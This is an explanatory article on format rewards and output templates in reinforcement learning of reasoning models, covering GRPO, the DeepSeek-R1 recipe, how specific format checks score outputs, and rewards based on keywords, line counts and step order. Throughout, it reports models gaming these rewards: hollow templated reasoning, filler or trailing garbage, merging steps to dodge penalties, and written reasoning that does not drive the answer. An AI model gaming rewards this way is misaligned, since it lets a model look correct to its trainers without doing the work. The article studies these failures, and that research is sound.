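# Format Rewards and Output Templates as Ways of Preserving Reasoning Structure

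## Format rewards, output templates and the structure they are meant to protect

A format reward is a score that a language model's output earns during training for having a required layout, regardless of what the text says. This layout, called the output template, may be a block of reasoning followed by an answer, or it may have a labelled section for each stage of a task. Developers use format rewards mostly to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them, before they answer. The labels suggest a reasoning structure, in which the task is divided into parts that do distinct work and later parts rely on earlier ones. However, a model can learn to produce the labels and layout without that structure.

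### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs. Reinforcement learning depends on that variety. The developer samples several complete outputs, or rollouts, for a prompt such as a mathematics problem, and a program gives each rollout a score, called its reward. An update then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, according to Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook. The model has no worked solution to copy at this stage. It mostly learns to do reliably what it already did occasionally, if that behaviour tended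 to coincide with high rewards.

Much of the work on format rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model produces a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout *i*, which sets how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

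A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A rollout that beats its group's average gets a positive advantage, and one that falls below it gets a negative advantage. If every rollout in the group has the same reward, the numerator and denominator are both zero, which is why implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.

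Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards has the side effect of enlarging advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct rollout among sixteen gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas if eight are correct, each gets 1.

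The formula yields one number for a whole rollout, and when the reward arrives only at the end, GRPO applies that number to every token. If a rollout reaches the right answer despite an arithmetic slip, GRPO therefore reinforces the slip, the tags around the reasoning and any filler between them as much as the answer.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

The common recipe for format rewards comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, trained only to continue text, and applied GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and no worked examples. GRPO takes less compute than rival methods, which usually need a second model of about the same size to estimate how good an output ought to be. DeepSeek used a fixed prompt to tell the model to reason first and then answer, putting each part in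 its own tags.

DeepSeek scored the rollouts with two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy reward was rule-based. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. In programming, a compiler checked the model's code against a set of test cases. The format reward was for putting the thinking between designated tags, which set it apart so that people could interpret and analyse it. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

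For these tasks, DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model, a second network trained to score outputs. In a large training run, the main model can drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would take more computing power and complicate the pipeline. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. A learned model that scores steps also invites reward hacking. Scoring steps can still improve results. A year earlier, in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step-by-step scores had beaten GRPO with scores for the finished output on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. But DeepSeek concluded that at scale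 the gain did not justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek deliberately limited the template's requirements to layout. It did not ask for reflection or any particular strategy because it wanted to observe how the model's reasoning developed without intervention. The original format reward was therefore not meant to preserve a chosen way of reasoning, though later developers have sometimes wanted it to do more.

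Many papers have followed R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025, up to that September, might owe something to R1. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses both of R1's rewards, for accuracy and for format, and adds a learned judge for open-ended questions. The weights vary. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), on mathematics, gives 0.1 for a properly marked answer, and *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, splits the total into 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), the format bonus can reach 0.75, against 1.0 for a correct answer. The stated reason for keeping it below 1.0 is to stop the model from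 chasing the template at the expense of correctness. The same scheme deducts points for an empty reasoning block, which suggests that models do not reliably put reasoning inside the tags.

### Why developers want a fixed layout

The most mundane reason for a fixed output format is that a program has to find the answer. A rollout may contain a dozen numbers, and only one is the result. If the model always puts the result in a box, a one-line search pattern can extract it, and as Lambert notes, this works however the model reached the result. Developers want this from an answer extractor, but it also means that the extractor has no bearing on the reasoning.

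People also need to be able to check the parts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an added reward for the proportion of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes a stronger case for legible steps. Rewarding each correct step encourages a process that humans have endorsed, whereas rewarding only the final result may reinforce one that nobody would approve of. A format reward is similar in that it also applies to steps, but an ordinary one checks only that each step is labelled, while process supervision requires a judgement on every step.

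The most ambitious motive is to preserve a decomposition that people have approved through training. Ought, a research organisation that worked on breaking reasoning into steps humans can follow, described in *The spectrum* (2022) how such a decomposition can be lost. When a designer divides a task into sensible components and then trains the whole system on one overall measure of success, performance improves, but the training "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks looks like a model of the world because it predicts the next state of the game. Yet the training only required the networks together to be consistent and to predict good moves, so the state in that network need not be one that a person would recognise. Ought was writing about separate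 networks, but the worry also applies to labelled sections of text that share a single outcome reward.

*Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of an approved decomposition. Its model reads a person's written statement and assesses it for conditions such as depression or stress. According to cognitive appraisal theory in psychology, events affect a person's mental state through their judgments, first of what the event means and then of whether they can cope with it. The template follows this theory in five tagged stages (stimulus, primary appraisal, secondary appraisal, reaction, mental state), and the format reward requires all five to be present, in order and filled in. The trained model beat the best reinforcement learning baseline by an average of 10.4 percentage points across eight datasets. That gain reflects the whole method, which also controls how varied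 the model's wording is at each stage. It does not show whether the text under "secondary appraisal" is really an appraisal of coping, or whether the diagnosis would have been different without it.

### Four meanings of "the structure was kept"

A developer who reports that a model kept its structure could mean any of four things, and a small word problem is enough to pull them apart. A baker makes 7 trays of 12 rolls and sells 59 rolls. How many are left? Suppose that the template requires a plan, some work, a check and an answer, and that two rollouts come back:

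| Section | Hollow output | Worked output |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Identify the important quantities and choose the right operation. | Find how many rolls the baker made, then take away those sold. |
| Work | Adding the given numbers leads to the result. | 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25. |
| Check | Substituting the result back confirms it. | 25 + 59 = 84, and 84 ÷ 12 = 7. |
| Answer | 25 | 25 |

**Format compliance** is the share of outputs that pass the format check. The outputs in both columns pass, and both give the right answer. Under the DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe, the hollow output and the worked output would therefore earn the same total reward and, in the same group, the same advantage. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) describes a format reward that "only checks structural compliance" and is meant to discourage outputs that leave out the reasoning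 or the prediction.

**Input dependence** is the degree to which the written reasoning differs according to the problem. The hollow plan, work and check would fit a question about train times equally well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, make the idea exact for agents, models that act over several turns. If *X* is the input and *Z* the reasoning, then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

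Here $H(Z)$ is the total variety in the reasoning, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety among rollouts for the same input. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures input dependence, the part of the variety that comes from differences between inputs. A model can phrase its boilerplate in many ways, so that $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero. The paper's term for this is template collapse. One of its tests computes how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning for each of 64 prompts, then checks whether the prompt that actually produced it gives the highest likelihood. For fully generic text, that happens about one time in 64, the rate expected by chance.

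**Correctness of each part** means that each section does its own job without error. The hollow work section describes the wrong operation, since adding the numbers in the baker's problem gives 78, and the hollow check reports a substitution that appears nowhere. The final answer is correct despite both faults. *FACT-E* (2026) treats the reliability of intermediate steps as a separate quantity because flawed or invented steps can often lead to a correct answer. A section can also depend on the input and still be wrong. A work section that reads "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 25" uses the baker's numbers but contains two mistakes that cancel out.

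**Downstream use** is the degree to which changing a section's content changes the answer or action that follows. Testing it requires an intervention, such as replacing "adding" with "dividing" in the hollow work section and letting the model write the rest. If the answer is still 25, the section had no effect on it. *RFEval* (2026) distinguishes this causal influence from consistency, which requires only that the reasoning and the answer agree. The worked output is consistent, but its reasoning might still have no effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that reasoning can look sufficient and closely match the answer even when the model answers directly from the prompt, which could easily happen with a sum this small.

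*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its written reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. Lanham and colleagues tested the first in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or removing steps, and the newer paper tests the second by planting errors. For example, if we change 84 to 94 in the worked output, a model that relies on its work should answer 35. If it answers 25, the answer may have come from something other than the written work, or the model may have noticed and corrected the error, so a single test of this kind needs careful interpretation.

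Of the four, a format reward measures only format compliance. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe has no reward term for the other three, so they would have to arise indirectly. This could happen if filling in the work section makes right answers more frequent. The accuracy reward would then favour rollouts that fill it in properly, and the format reward would have helped by providing a place for the work. But when the model can solve a problem without the work, neither reward distinguishes between the two columns of the table.

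## What a format check accepts

A format check is an ordinary program, often a dozen lines or fewer, so anyone with the code can work out exactly which outputs it rewards.

### Three checks, line by line

In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on logic puzzles. In one kind, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.0. Two format rewards, adapted from Hugging Face's Open-R1 code, had a weight of 0.05 each.

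One format check counts tags. It adds 0.25 to the score for each of four tags that occurs exactly once in the output: the opening and closing thinking tags and the opening and closing answer tags. A model that writes the opening thinking tag a second time, even just to mention it, loses 0.25. The order of the tags does not affect the score, so an output containing only the four tags in reverse order would score 1.0.

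The other is a pattern match. It uses a regular expression, a compact notation for describing the shape of a text. With capitals standing in for the tags, and spaces added for legibility, the expression is:

`THINK_OPEN .*? THINK_CLOSE \s? ANSWER_OPEN .*? ANSWER_CLOSE`

The symbols `.*?` match any run of characters, including a run of length zero. The symbols `\s?` allow at most one space or line break between the two blocks. If the function finds this pattern anywhere in the output, the reward is

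$$\frac{\text{length of the matching text}}{\text{length of the whole output}}$$

The partial credit goes to outputs that contain the complete template with extra text before or after it. If a tag is missing, the output does not match and the reward is zero.

A third check comes from TRL, a library that Hugging Face maintains for training language models. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes a function that returns 1.0 if the think tags enclose the reasoning and 0.0 otherwise. Mintlify, a documentation site, gives the expression behind it, which in the same notation is:

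`^ THINK_OPEN (?! .* THINK_OPEN) (.*?) THINK_CLOSE .* $`

The output must begin with the opening tag. The part in the first brackets rules out a second opening tag, a closing tag must appear later, and the last `.*` accepts anything after that. The function does not check for answer tags. Swift's *Reward Function*, the documentation of another training library, describes a check that requires both pairs of tags and also returns either 1.0 or 0.0.

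Hugging Face's TRL comes with unit tests, which check that a function behaves as its developers intend. The tests for the format reward include five outputs that should earn the full reward. One of them has nothing between its think tags and is labelled "Empty reasoning" in a comment, so the function accepts an empty block by design. The other four contain variants of the filler sentence "This is my reasoning". Nine more outputs should score zero, each because a tag is missing, misplaced or repeated.

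### Five outputs for the baker's problem

The baker who makes 7 trays of 12 rolls and sells 59 of them is enough to compare the three checks. Suppose that five outputs all give the right answer, 25, inside the answer block, with no spaces between the tags and the text. The sound reasoning is "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25." The filler is "Bread is one of the oldest prepared foods, and bakers in many countries still shape each loaf by hand." The output with a missing tag lacks the one that closes the thinking, and the garbage is 64 random letters after the closing answer tag. Applying the code gives these scores:

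| Output | Tag count | Pattern match | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Empty think block | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Filler about bread | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sound reasoning, one tag missing | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sound reasoning, then garbage | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 0.50 comes from counting characters. The four tags take up 32 characters, the reasoning 30 and the answer 2, so the template accounts for 64 of the 128.

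If the answer extractor finds 25 in every output, the first three outputs each receive a total reward of 1.10 under SATQuest's weights. The output with garbage receives 1.075, and the one with the missing tag receives 1.0375. An output with no reasoning therefore scores 0.0625 higher than a complete solution with a missing tag. This small gap can still matter because GRPO rescales the differences within each group.

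Which tag is missing also matters. If the output lacked its closing answer tag instead, the tag count would still give 0.75 and the pattern match would still give zero, but TRL's check would give the full reward.

TRL also has an accuracy reward for reasoning models. According to Mintlify, the function discards everything up to the last closing think tag and grades only what comes after. An output without that tag scores zero for accuracy, even if its answer is correct. TRL's format check also ignores what the reasoning block contains, so a developer who combines the two functions still leaves the content of the reasoning ungraded.

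The identical scores in the top three rows follow from how these checks work. Let $T(s)$ be an output with the text $s$ in its reasoning block and the correct template around it, and let $F$ be a check that depends only on the tags. Then

$$F(T(s)) = F(T(s'))$$

for any two texts $s$ and $s'$ that do not themselves contain tags. Such a check cannot prefer good content to bad, because the difference between their scores is always zero. Giving the format reward a larger weight does not help, since it only multiplies that zero. The check can move a model towards the template, but once every output in a group follows the template, it has nothing more to contribute.

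The pattern match departs slightly from this rule, in an unhelpful way. When an output has text outside the template, its score depends on the length of the template's contents. Suppose the output with 64 letters of garbage contained the sentence about bread instead of the arithmetic. The template would then take up 136 of 200 characters, and the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.68 only because the irrelevant sentence is longer.

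These checks can also reject good reasoning for trivial reasons. TRL's check gives a zero if even a single word comes before the opening tag, and the pattern match gives a zero if there is a blank line between the two blocks. The prompt can also cause a failure. Hugging Face's *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, an online discussion among Open-R1's developers, concerns models whose prompt already ends with the opening think tag. The model continues from that tag and doesn't need to repeat it. The format check received only the model's output, so it was unlikely ever to find a match. One developer proposed putting the tag back before running the check.

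### Requiring more text

The obvious way to prevent an empty thinking block is to require some text in it. One example in the reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, scores the thinking as 1 if it contains any text, even a single full stop, and 0 otherwise.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a stricter format check in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics questions in ten languages, with one point for a correct answer and one for the format. The format point requires a marked thinking section, an answer after a fixed sign, and at least 100 characters of reasoning. The minimum length is meant to prevent shortcuts, such as writing only a few words before the answer.

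The 100-character minimum stops that shortcut, but it would reject the sound solution to the baker's problem, which has only 30 characters, and accept the sentence about bread, which has 102. On harder problems, a real solution will usually exceed 100 characters anyway, so the rule doesn't affect it. The rule also makes avoiding the reasoning only slightly harder, since one generic sentence is enough to pass. The amount of content it requires varies within this training set, because 100 characters of Chinese can hold much more than 100 characters of English.

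Other designers try to prevent too much text. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) trained small models to detect when an AI agent has strayed from its task and decide what to do about it. The agent's recovery depends on a chain of short reports, so one of their rewards gives a full bonus for reasoning below a small word limit, less for reasoning slightly above it, and nothing beyond that. As they describe the rule, an empty block would also qualify for the full bonus. Setting both a minimum and a maximum would keep the reasoning within a range of lengths, but any text in that range would still pass.

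### Requiring a proper ending

The output with trailing garbage got full marks from TRL's check and from the tag count. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Ring-Zero*, where they compared two format rewards on a base model with 104 billion parameters, the smaller of the project's two models. Format A required a think block and allowed anything after it, much like TRL's check. Format B required a think block, an answer block, and then the special token that ends the model's output.

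With Format A, outputs quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had given its answer and then added garbled text without stopping properly. With Format B, only outputs that ended properly received credit, and outputs did not grow in this way. The team used Format B in all later training, including for its trillion-parameter model.

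The garbage earned no extra reward, so Tang and colleagues may be overstating it when they say that the model exploited the loose format. Format A did not penalise the garbage, but something else probably encouraged the length. In the first stage of training, the team summed the learning signal over all the tokens in an output without dividing by their number, which gives long outputs more influence. They found that this made outputs grow even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. If the comparison of formats used the same setting, the loose check allowed growth that the setting was already causing.

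El Hamraoui and colleagues take a milder approach, using a tag count like SATQuest's but subtracting a small penalty proportional to the length of any text after the closing answer tag. They also add a small bonus when the two pairs of tags appear in the right order and a larger one when the spacing is exact as well, so that a model can learn the loose format before the strict one. Graded rewards help a model that rarely produces the template at first, because an all-or-nothing check would give nearly all its outputs the same score of zero.

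Neither remedy checks the content of the think block. Of the five outputs for the baker's problem, Format B would reject the one with a missing tag and the one with garbage. It would still give the same point to the one with the arithmetic, the one with an empty block and the one with a sentence about bread.

### Requiring more labels

A longer template may seem harder to satisfy with hollow text. *RAVEN++* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, trained a model to find rule violations in video advertisements. The model's reasoning must contain three labelled parts in order: a content summarization, a risk analysis and a conclusion. The model must then give a Y or N for whether the advertisement breaks a rule, followed by one or more result blocks that each list a major category and a sub-category of violation and the stretch of video where it occurs. The format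 reward is 1 if the whole layout is present and 0 otherwise.

The template specifies which topics the model should cover, but the check confirms only that the headings are present. A model could write "a product advertisement" under the summary, "the video may break a rule" under the risk analysis and "there is a violation" under the conclusion. It could repeat this text for every advertisement it flags and receive the full format reward each time. Counting numbered steps or reasoning keywords has the same problem, because a model can produce those without reasoning.

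Ji and colleagues added a separate reward for the reasoning text because an earlier version of their system sometimes wrote reasoning that contradicted its own verdict. This reward measures how similar the reasoning is to an analysis by a much larger model, Qwen-72B. Other rewards compare the verdict, the categories and the timing with human labels. Over three phases of training, the format reward's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, while the similarity reward's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there. Training emphasizes format first because the layout is complicated and early mistakes in it can carry over into later tasks. The similarity reward depends on content, but two analyses can closely resemble each other and still disagree about the one detail that decides the case.

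El Hamraoui and colleagues use the most elaborate check of this kind. Their model plays a different role at each of the five stages of the diagnosis, and each time it must put its answer in JSON, a standard notation for data with named fields. Eight rules cover the tags, their order, the length of the text, the validity of the JSON, the names of the fields and the values in them. For example, the field that records whether a step was on task must contain Y or N, and the field that explains why must stay under a word limit. An explanation such as "this step does not match the task" would meet that limit for any step the model rejects.

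The researchers acknowledge that the eight rules cannot distinguish text based on the prompt from "generic filler that happens to pass the schema check". Their ninth reward is therefore a score from another language model, which is instructed to ignore formatting. This model gives 1.0 for text that is concrete, correct and based on the prompt, 0.5 for text that is generic but not wrong, and 0.0 for text that is empty, invented or contradictory.

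Scores for using the right fields rose more than the judge's scores. On 100 prompts not used in training, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) went from 0.08 to 0.97 on the fields and from 0.47 to 0.66 with the judge. Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) went from 0.67 to 0.98 on the fields and from 0.71 to 0.90 with the judge. The scales are not directly comparable, and a judge can make mistakes. Still, the Qwen model's layout was nearly perfect after training, while its content was, on average, closer to the judge's mark for generic text than to its mark for concrete text, even though the training also rewarded content.

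### What the checks do secure

A fixed layout, like the boxed answer in mathematics, lets a program find the answer it has to grade. This matters even more in SATQuest, where the answer is a string of ones and zeros, for instance one digit for each variable in the formula. Several strings may be correct, so the program has to extract the exact string the model gave and cannot just search the output for one known solution.

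Clean endings save computing time, and they matter when another program uses the output. In the system by El Hamraoui and colleagues, the report from one stage becomes the input to the next, and a fixed set of fields means the next stage doesn't have to interpret free text. The team tested the system on 40 tasks in which a planted instruction had diverted an agent. The agent's completion score was 0% when an untrained Granite model did the diagnosis and 27.5% when the trained model did it, compared with 35.3% when nobody had diverted the agent. The training rewarded content as well as layout, so not all of that gain can be attributed to the format rewards.

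There is also some evidence that a format reward keeps small models' output from deteriorating. When Wu and colleagues removed theirs, the models often skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, particularly in languages such as Thai and Swahili and at the smallest size, 1.5 billion parameters. The 100-character minimum directly discourages skipping, but irrelevant or repeated text inside the thinking section counts towards it, so any improvement there must have been indirect.

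Finally, the tags show both programs and human readers where the reasoning is supposed to be. The similarity reward in RAVEN++ and the judge in the drift system both need a way to identify the text they compare or grade.

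## Rewards for step markers, keywords and step order

A check that looks only at tags will accept an irrelevant sentence as well as an arithmetic solution, if both are correctly tagged. Some developers therefore check the reasoning block for features that tend to accompany step-by-step work, such as line breaks, numbered lists and words like "therefore". A program can count these as easily as it counts tags, without a second model to judge the steps.

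### Counting connectives and numbered lists

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried such a reward while training Qwen3 models on multiple-choice medical questions. The questions come from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug may treat which disease, and answering one means chaining several facts together. Their "thinking quality" reward has three parts:

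- 50% for reasoning longer than 20 characters
- 30% for the number of words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally"
- 20% for numbered lists

A separate penalty discourages repetition.

The sound solution to the baker's problem, at 30 characters, would earn only the 50% for length. The following text solves nothing but would score higher, because it would earn credit in all three parts: "1. First, read the problem. 2. Then, choose a method. 3. Therefore, a result follows. 4. Finally, state it."

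Kansal and Jha report that the thinking-quality reward showed some early promise in making outputs more readable, but it was often unstable and often led to reward hacking, with the model writing chains of reasoning that achieved little. They give no accuracy figure for this reward alone. The closest evidence comes from their 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.86% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning with all their rewards, including thinking quality, lowered its score to 55.21%, while their best combination, which left out thinking quality, raised it to 82.20%.

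The thinking quality reward may not have caused the whole collapse, since the full mixture also rewarded similarity to a larger model's reasoning. Even a simpler mixture of two rewards, one for correct answers and one for mentioning the relevant medical facts, scored only 68.03%, although each reward alone gave about 79%.

The group size may also have made the training fragile, since Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question. When two rewards differ, GRPO's rescaling gives them advantages of +1 and −1, however small the gap. If two rollouts are otherwise tied, one extra "therefore" can determine which one the update reinforces.

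Their best combination also matches words, but takes them from the facts behind each question. One of its two rewards measures how many of the medical terms on the question's path through the graph appear in the reasoning, with a bonus for at least two. Generic text earns little because these terms vary by question, unlike "therefore", which fits any question. The reward still does not check that the model connects the terms correctly, and a model can include some of them just by restating the question.

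### A reward for three lines

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, got better results with an even cruder count. They asked a language model, Kimi K2, to write 50 reward functions, and tested each one by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Every run also used three fixed rewards, two for tags and one for the answer.

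The best of the 50 rewards counts the non-blank lines in the thinking block. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. The model trained with it solved 64.9% of the test problems, compared with 43.8% for the model trained with the fixed rewards alone.

Since any three lines would earn the 3 points, Ahmadi and colleagues audited the trained model's outputs on all 1,319 test problems. The thinking blocks averaged 6.13 lines, with 6.47 in correct outputs and 5.51 in incorrect ones. The share of lines containing a calculation was 0.63 in correct outputs and 0.51 in incorrect ones. The researchers argue that if the model were padding, these figures would be similar for correct and incorrect outputs, or higher for incorrect ones.

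The audit is good evidence against the crudest hack, in which the model writes three filler lines and then guesses. The average output has twice as many lines as the reward requires, and more than half of those lines contain arithmetic.

The audit cannot show whether the reward changed the number of lines, because it has no count for a model trained without that reward. If training had added two filler lines to every output, correct outputs would still be about one line longer than incorrect ones. The share of lines with arithmetic would have fallen, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The researchers also present the audit as evidence against padding with empty lines, but such padding could not have increased the reward because the function ignores empty lines. They acknowledge that subtler hacks remain possible. Even when a correct answer comes with more arithmetic, it may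 not depend on that arithmetic.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from placing answers inside the required tags, since the main score counts any answer outside them as wrong. Accepting answers from anywhere in the output raises accuracy only from 64.9% to 66.9% for the line-count reward, but from 58.5% to 67.7% for a combination of the three best rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report this more lenient score for the fixed rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point gap reflects better reasoning.

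Three of the other rewards ruined the model, even with the fixed rewards still on:

| What the reward favours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, with the largest bonus for at most 30 words of thinking | 3.0% |
| Thinking that does not contain the correct answer | 5.5% |
| Between 100 and 400 characters of thinking | 9.4% |

With the first, the model wrote an almost empty thinking block and then an arbitrary number. The second was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, but sound working usually contains the answer too, as in "84 − 59 = 25". The researchers report that the third cut off the working on harder problems.

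Rewards for step markers, keywords and step order all target surface features, as the line-count reward does. The difference is probably that these three often conflict with good reasoning, while the line count rarely does, because a worked solution to a GSM8K problem tends to run to several lines anyway.

### Penalising paragraphs and reflection words

Other developers count steps because they want fewer of them. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, present Step Pruner, a method for shortening the reasoning of models that write far more than a problem needs. It treats each paragraph as a step. For each problem, it finds the correct rollout with the fewest paragraphs, $S^*$, and scores a rollout with $S$ paragraphs as

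$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - 0.01 \times \max(0,\ S - S^*)$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the average output fell from 4,053 tokens to 1,353, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.0%. On AIME 2024, outputs shrank by 70% and accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem in thirty.

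Early in training, the model wrote fewer paragraphs and its outputs became shorter. Later, it began merging several steps into one paragraph, so the paragraphs grew and the outputs stopped getting shorter. In the baker's problem, putting both calculations in one paragraph would avoid a penalty of 0.01 without changing the reasoning. Wu and colleagues consider this merging an exploitation of the reward, and they stop training once outputs no longer get shorter. When they made the penalty ten times larger, the model began merging steps early and its final outputs were longer. They also warn that merged paragraphs can be harder to read.

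The Step Pruner paper justifies counting paragraphs as reasoning steps by having Gemini 2.5 count the steps in 2,000 responses. The correlation between step and paragraph counts was 0.661. Gemini's instructions specified where paragraphs end and required it to count even short ones, which may have inflated the correlation. The responses also came from the model before Step Pruner training, so the correlation is a poor guide to how well paragraph counts reflect steps once the model has a reason to merge paragraphs.

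A penalty can remove particular words even more easily. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. The model's Instruct version is meant to answer without long deliberation, but an early version began to deliberate in its answers during reinforcement learning, repeatedly writing "wait". JetBrains reduced the reward for correct answers according to how many words or phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me think" they contained. Near the end of training, mathematics rollouts averaged 7.3 of these markers without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

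The same comparison gives 0.75 markers per 1,000 characters without the penalty and 0.21 with it. Together, these figures imply that the average response was about 9,700 characters long without the penalty and 2,900 with it. So the model probably deliberated less, and it also used these words less often in what it did write. The counts don't show whether it kept reconsidering in other words. When a small change to the reward can cut a marker's frequency to a twelfth, that frequency is weak evidence of how much a model checks its work.

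### Comparing the order of step labels

All of these counts ignore order. If $m(s_i)$ is the number of markers in step $s_i$, then the total

$$C(s_1, \dots, s_n) = m(s_1) + \dots + m(s_n)$$

stays the same when the steps are shuffled. A solution that states its conclusion, then checks it, and only then introduces the numbers would score as well as one in the right order.

Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, designed a reward that takes step order into account. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 worked examples in which each step begins with one of 23 tags, such as "decompose", "verify" or "summarize". They then used GRPO with a reward that compares the tags of different rollouts for the same problem.

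The comparison finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tags that appears in both rollouts in the same order, possibly with other tags in between. Suppose one rollout has the tags decompose, formalize, verify, complete, in that order, and another has assumption, decompose, verify, alternative, complete. Their longest common subsequence is decompose, verify, complete. A correct rollout scores higher when it shares such a sequence with other correct rollouts and lower when it shares one with incorrect rollouts.

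The reward also weights each shared step by its length, so that a model cannot raise its score by writing longer steps. Among correct rollouts, this weighting directly favours brevity. If two correct rollouts use the same tags in the same order, the formula gives a rollout 0.5 when its steps are as long as the other's, 0.75 when they are half as long, and 0.25 when they are twice as long.

Over 250 updates with the tag-order reward, the average correct solution on MATH500 went from 9.57 tagged steps to 11.56, while its length fell from 1,873 tokens to 1,504, or from about 196 tokens per step to 130. When Dong and Fan rewarded accuracy instead, the number of steps also rose, to 10.85, but the length hardly changed. Average accuracy on three larger mathematics benchmarks ended at 56.0% with the tag-order reward and 55.2% with the accuracy reward, a difference too small to distinguish them given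 margins of about two points.

The reward compares only the tags and lengths of the steps, not their text. One of Dong and Fan's sample outputs converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and gets the right answer. The step tagged "reverse" states that the usual formula is undefined at this point and then works out where the point lies, which does not reverse anything. The reward would still match this step with any other step tagged "reverse". It could also favour one fixed sequence of tags for every problem, as long as the answers were right. Dong and Fan tried to discourage this by varying the selection and order of the tags listed in the prompt.

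### What "structure" means in worked examples

The best-known argument that form matters more than content comes from supervised fine-tuning, not from rewards. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, not content, is what matters!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged set. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

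| Examples used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
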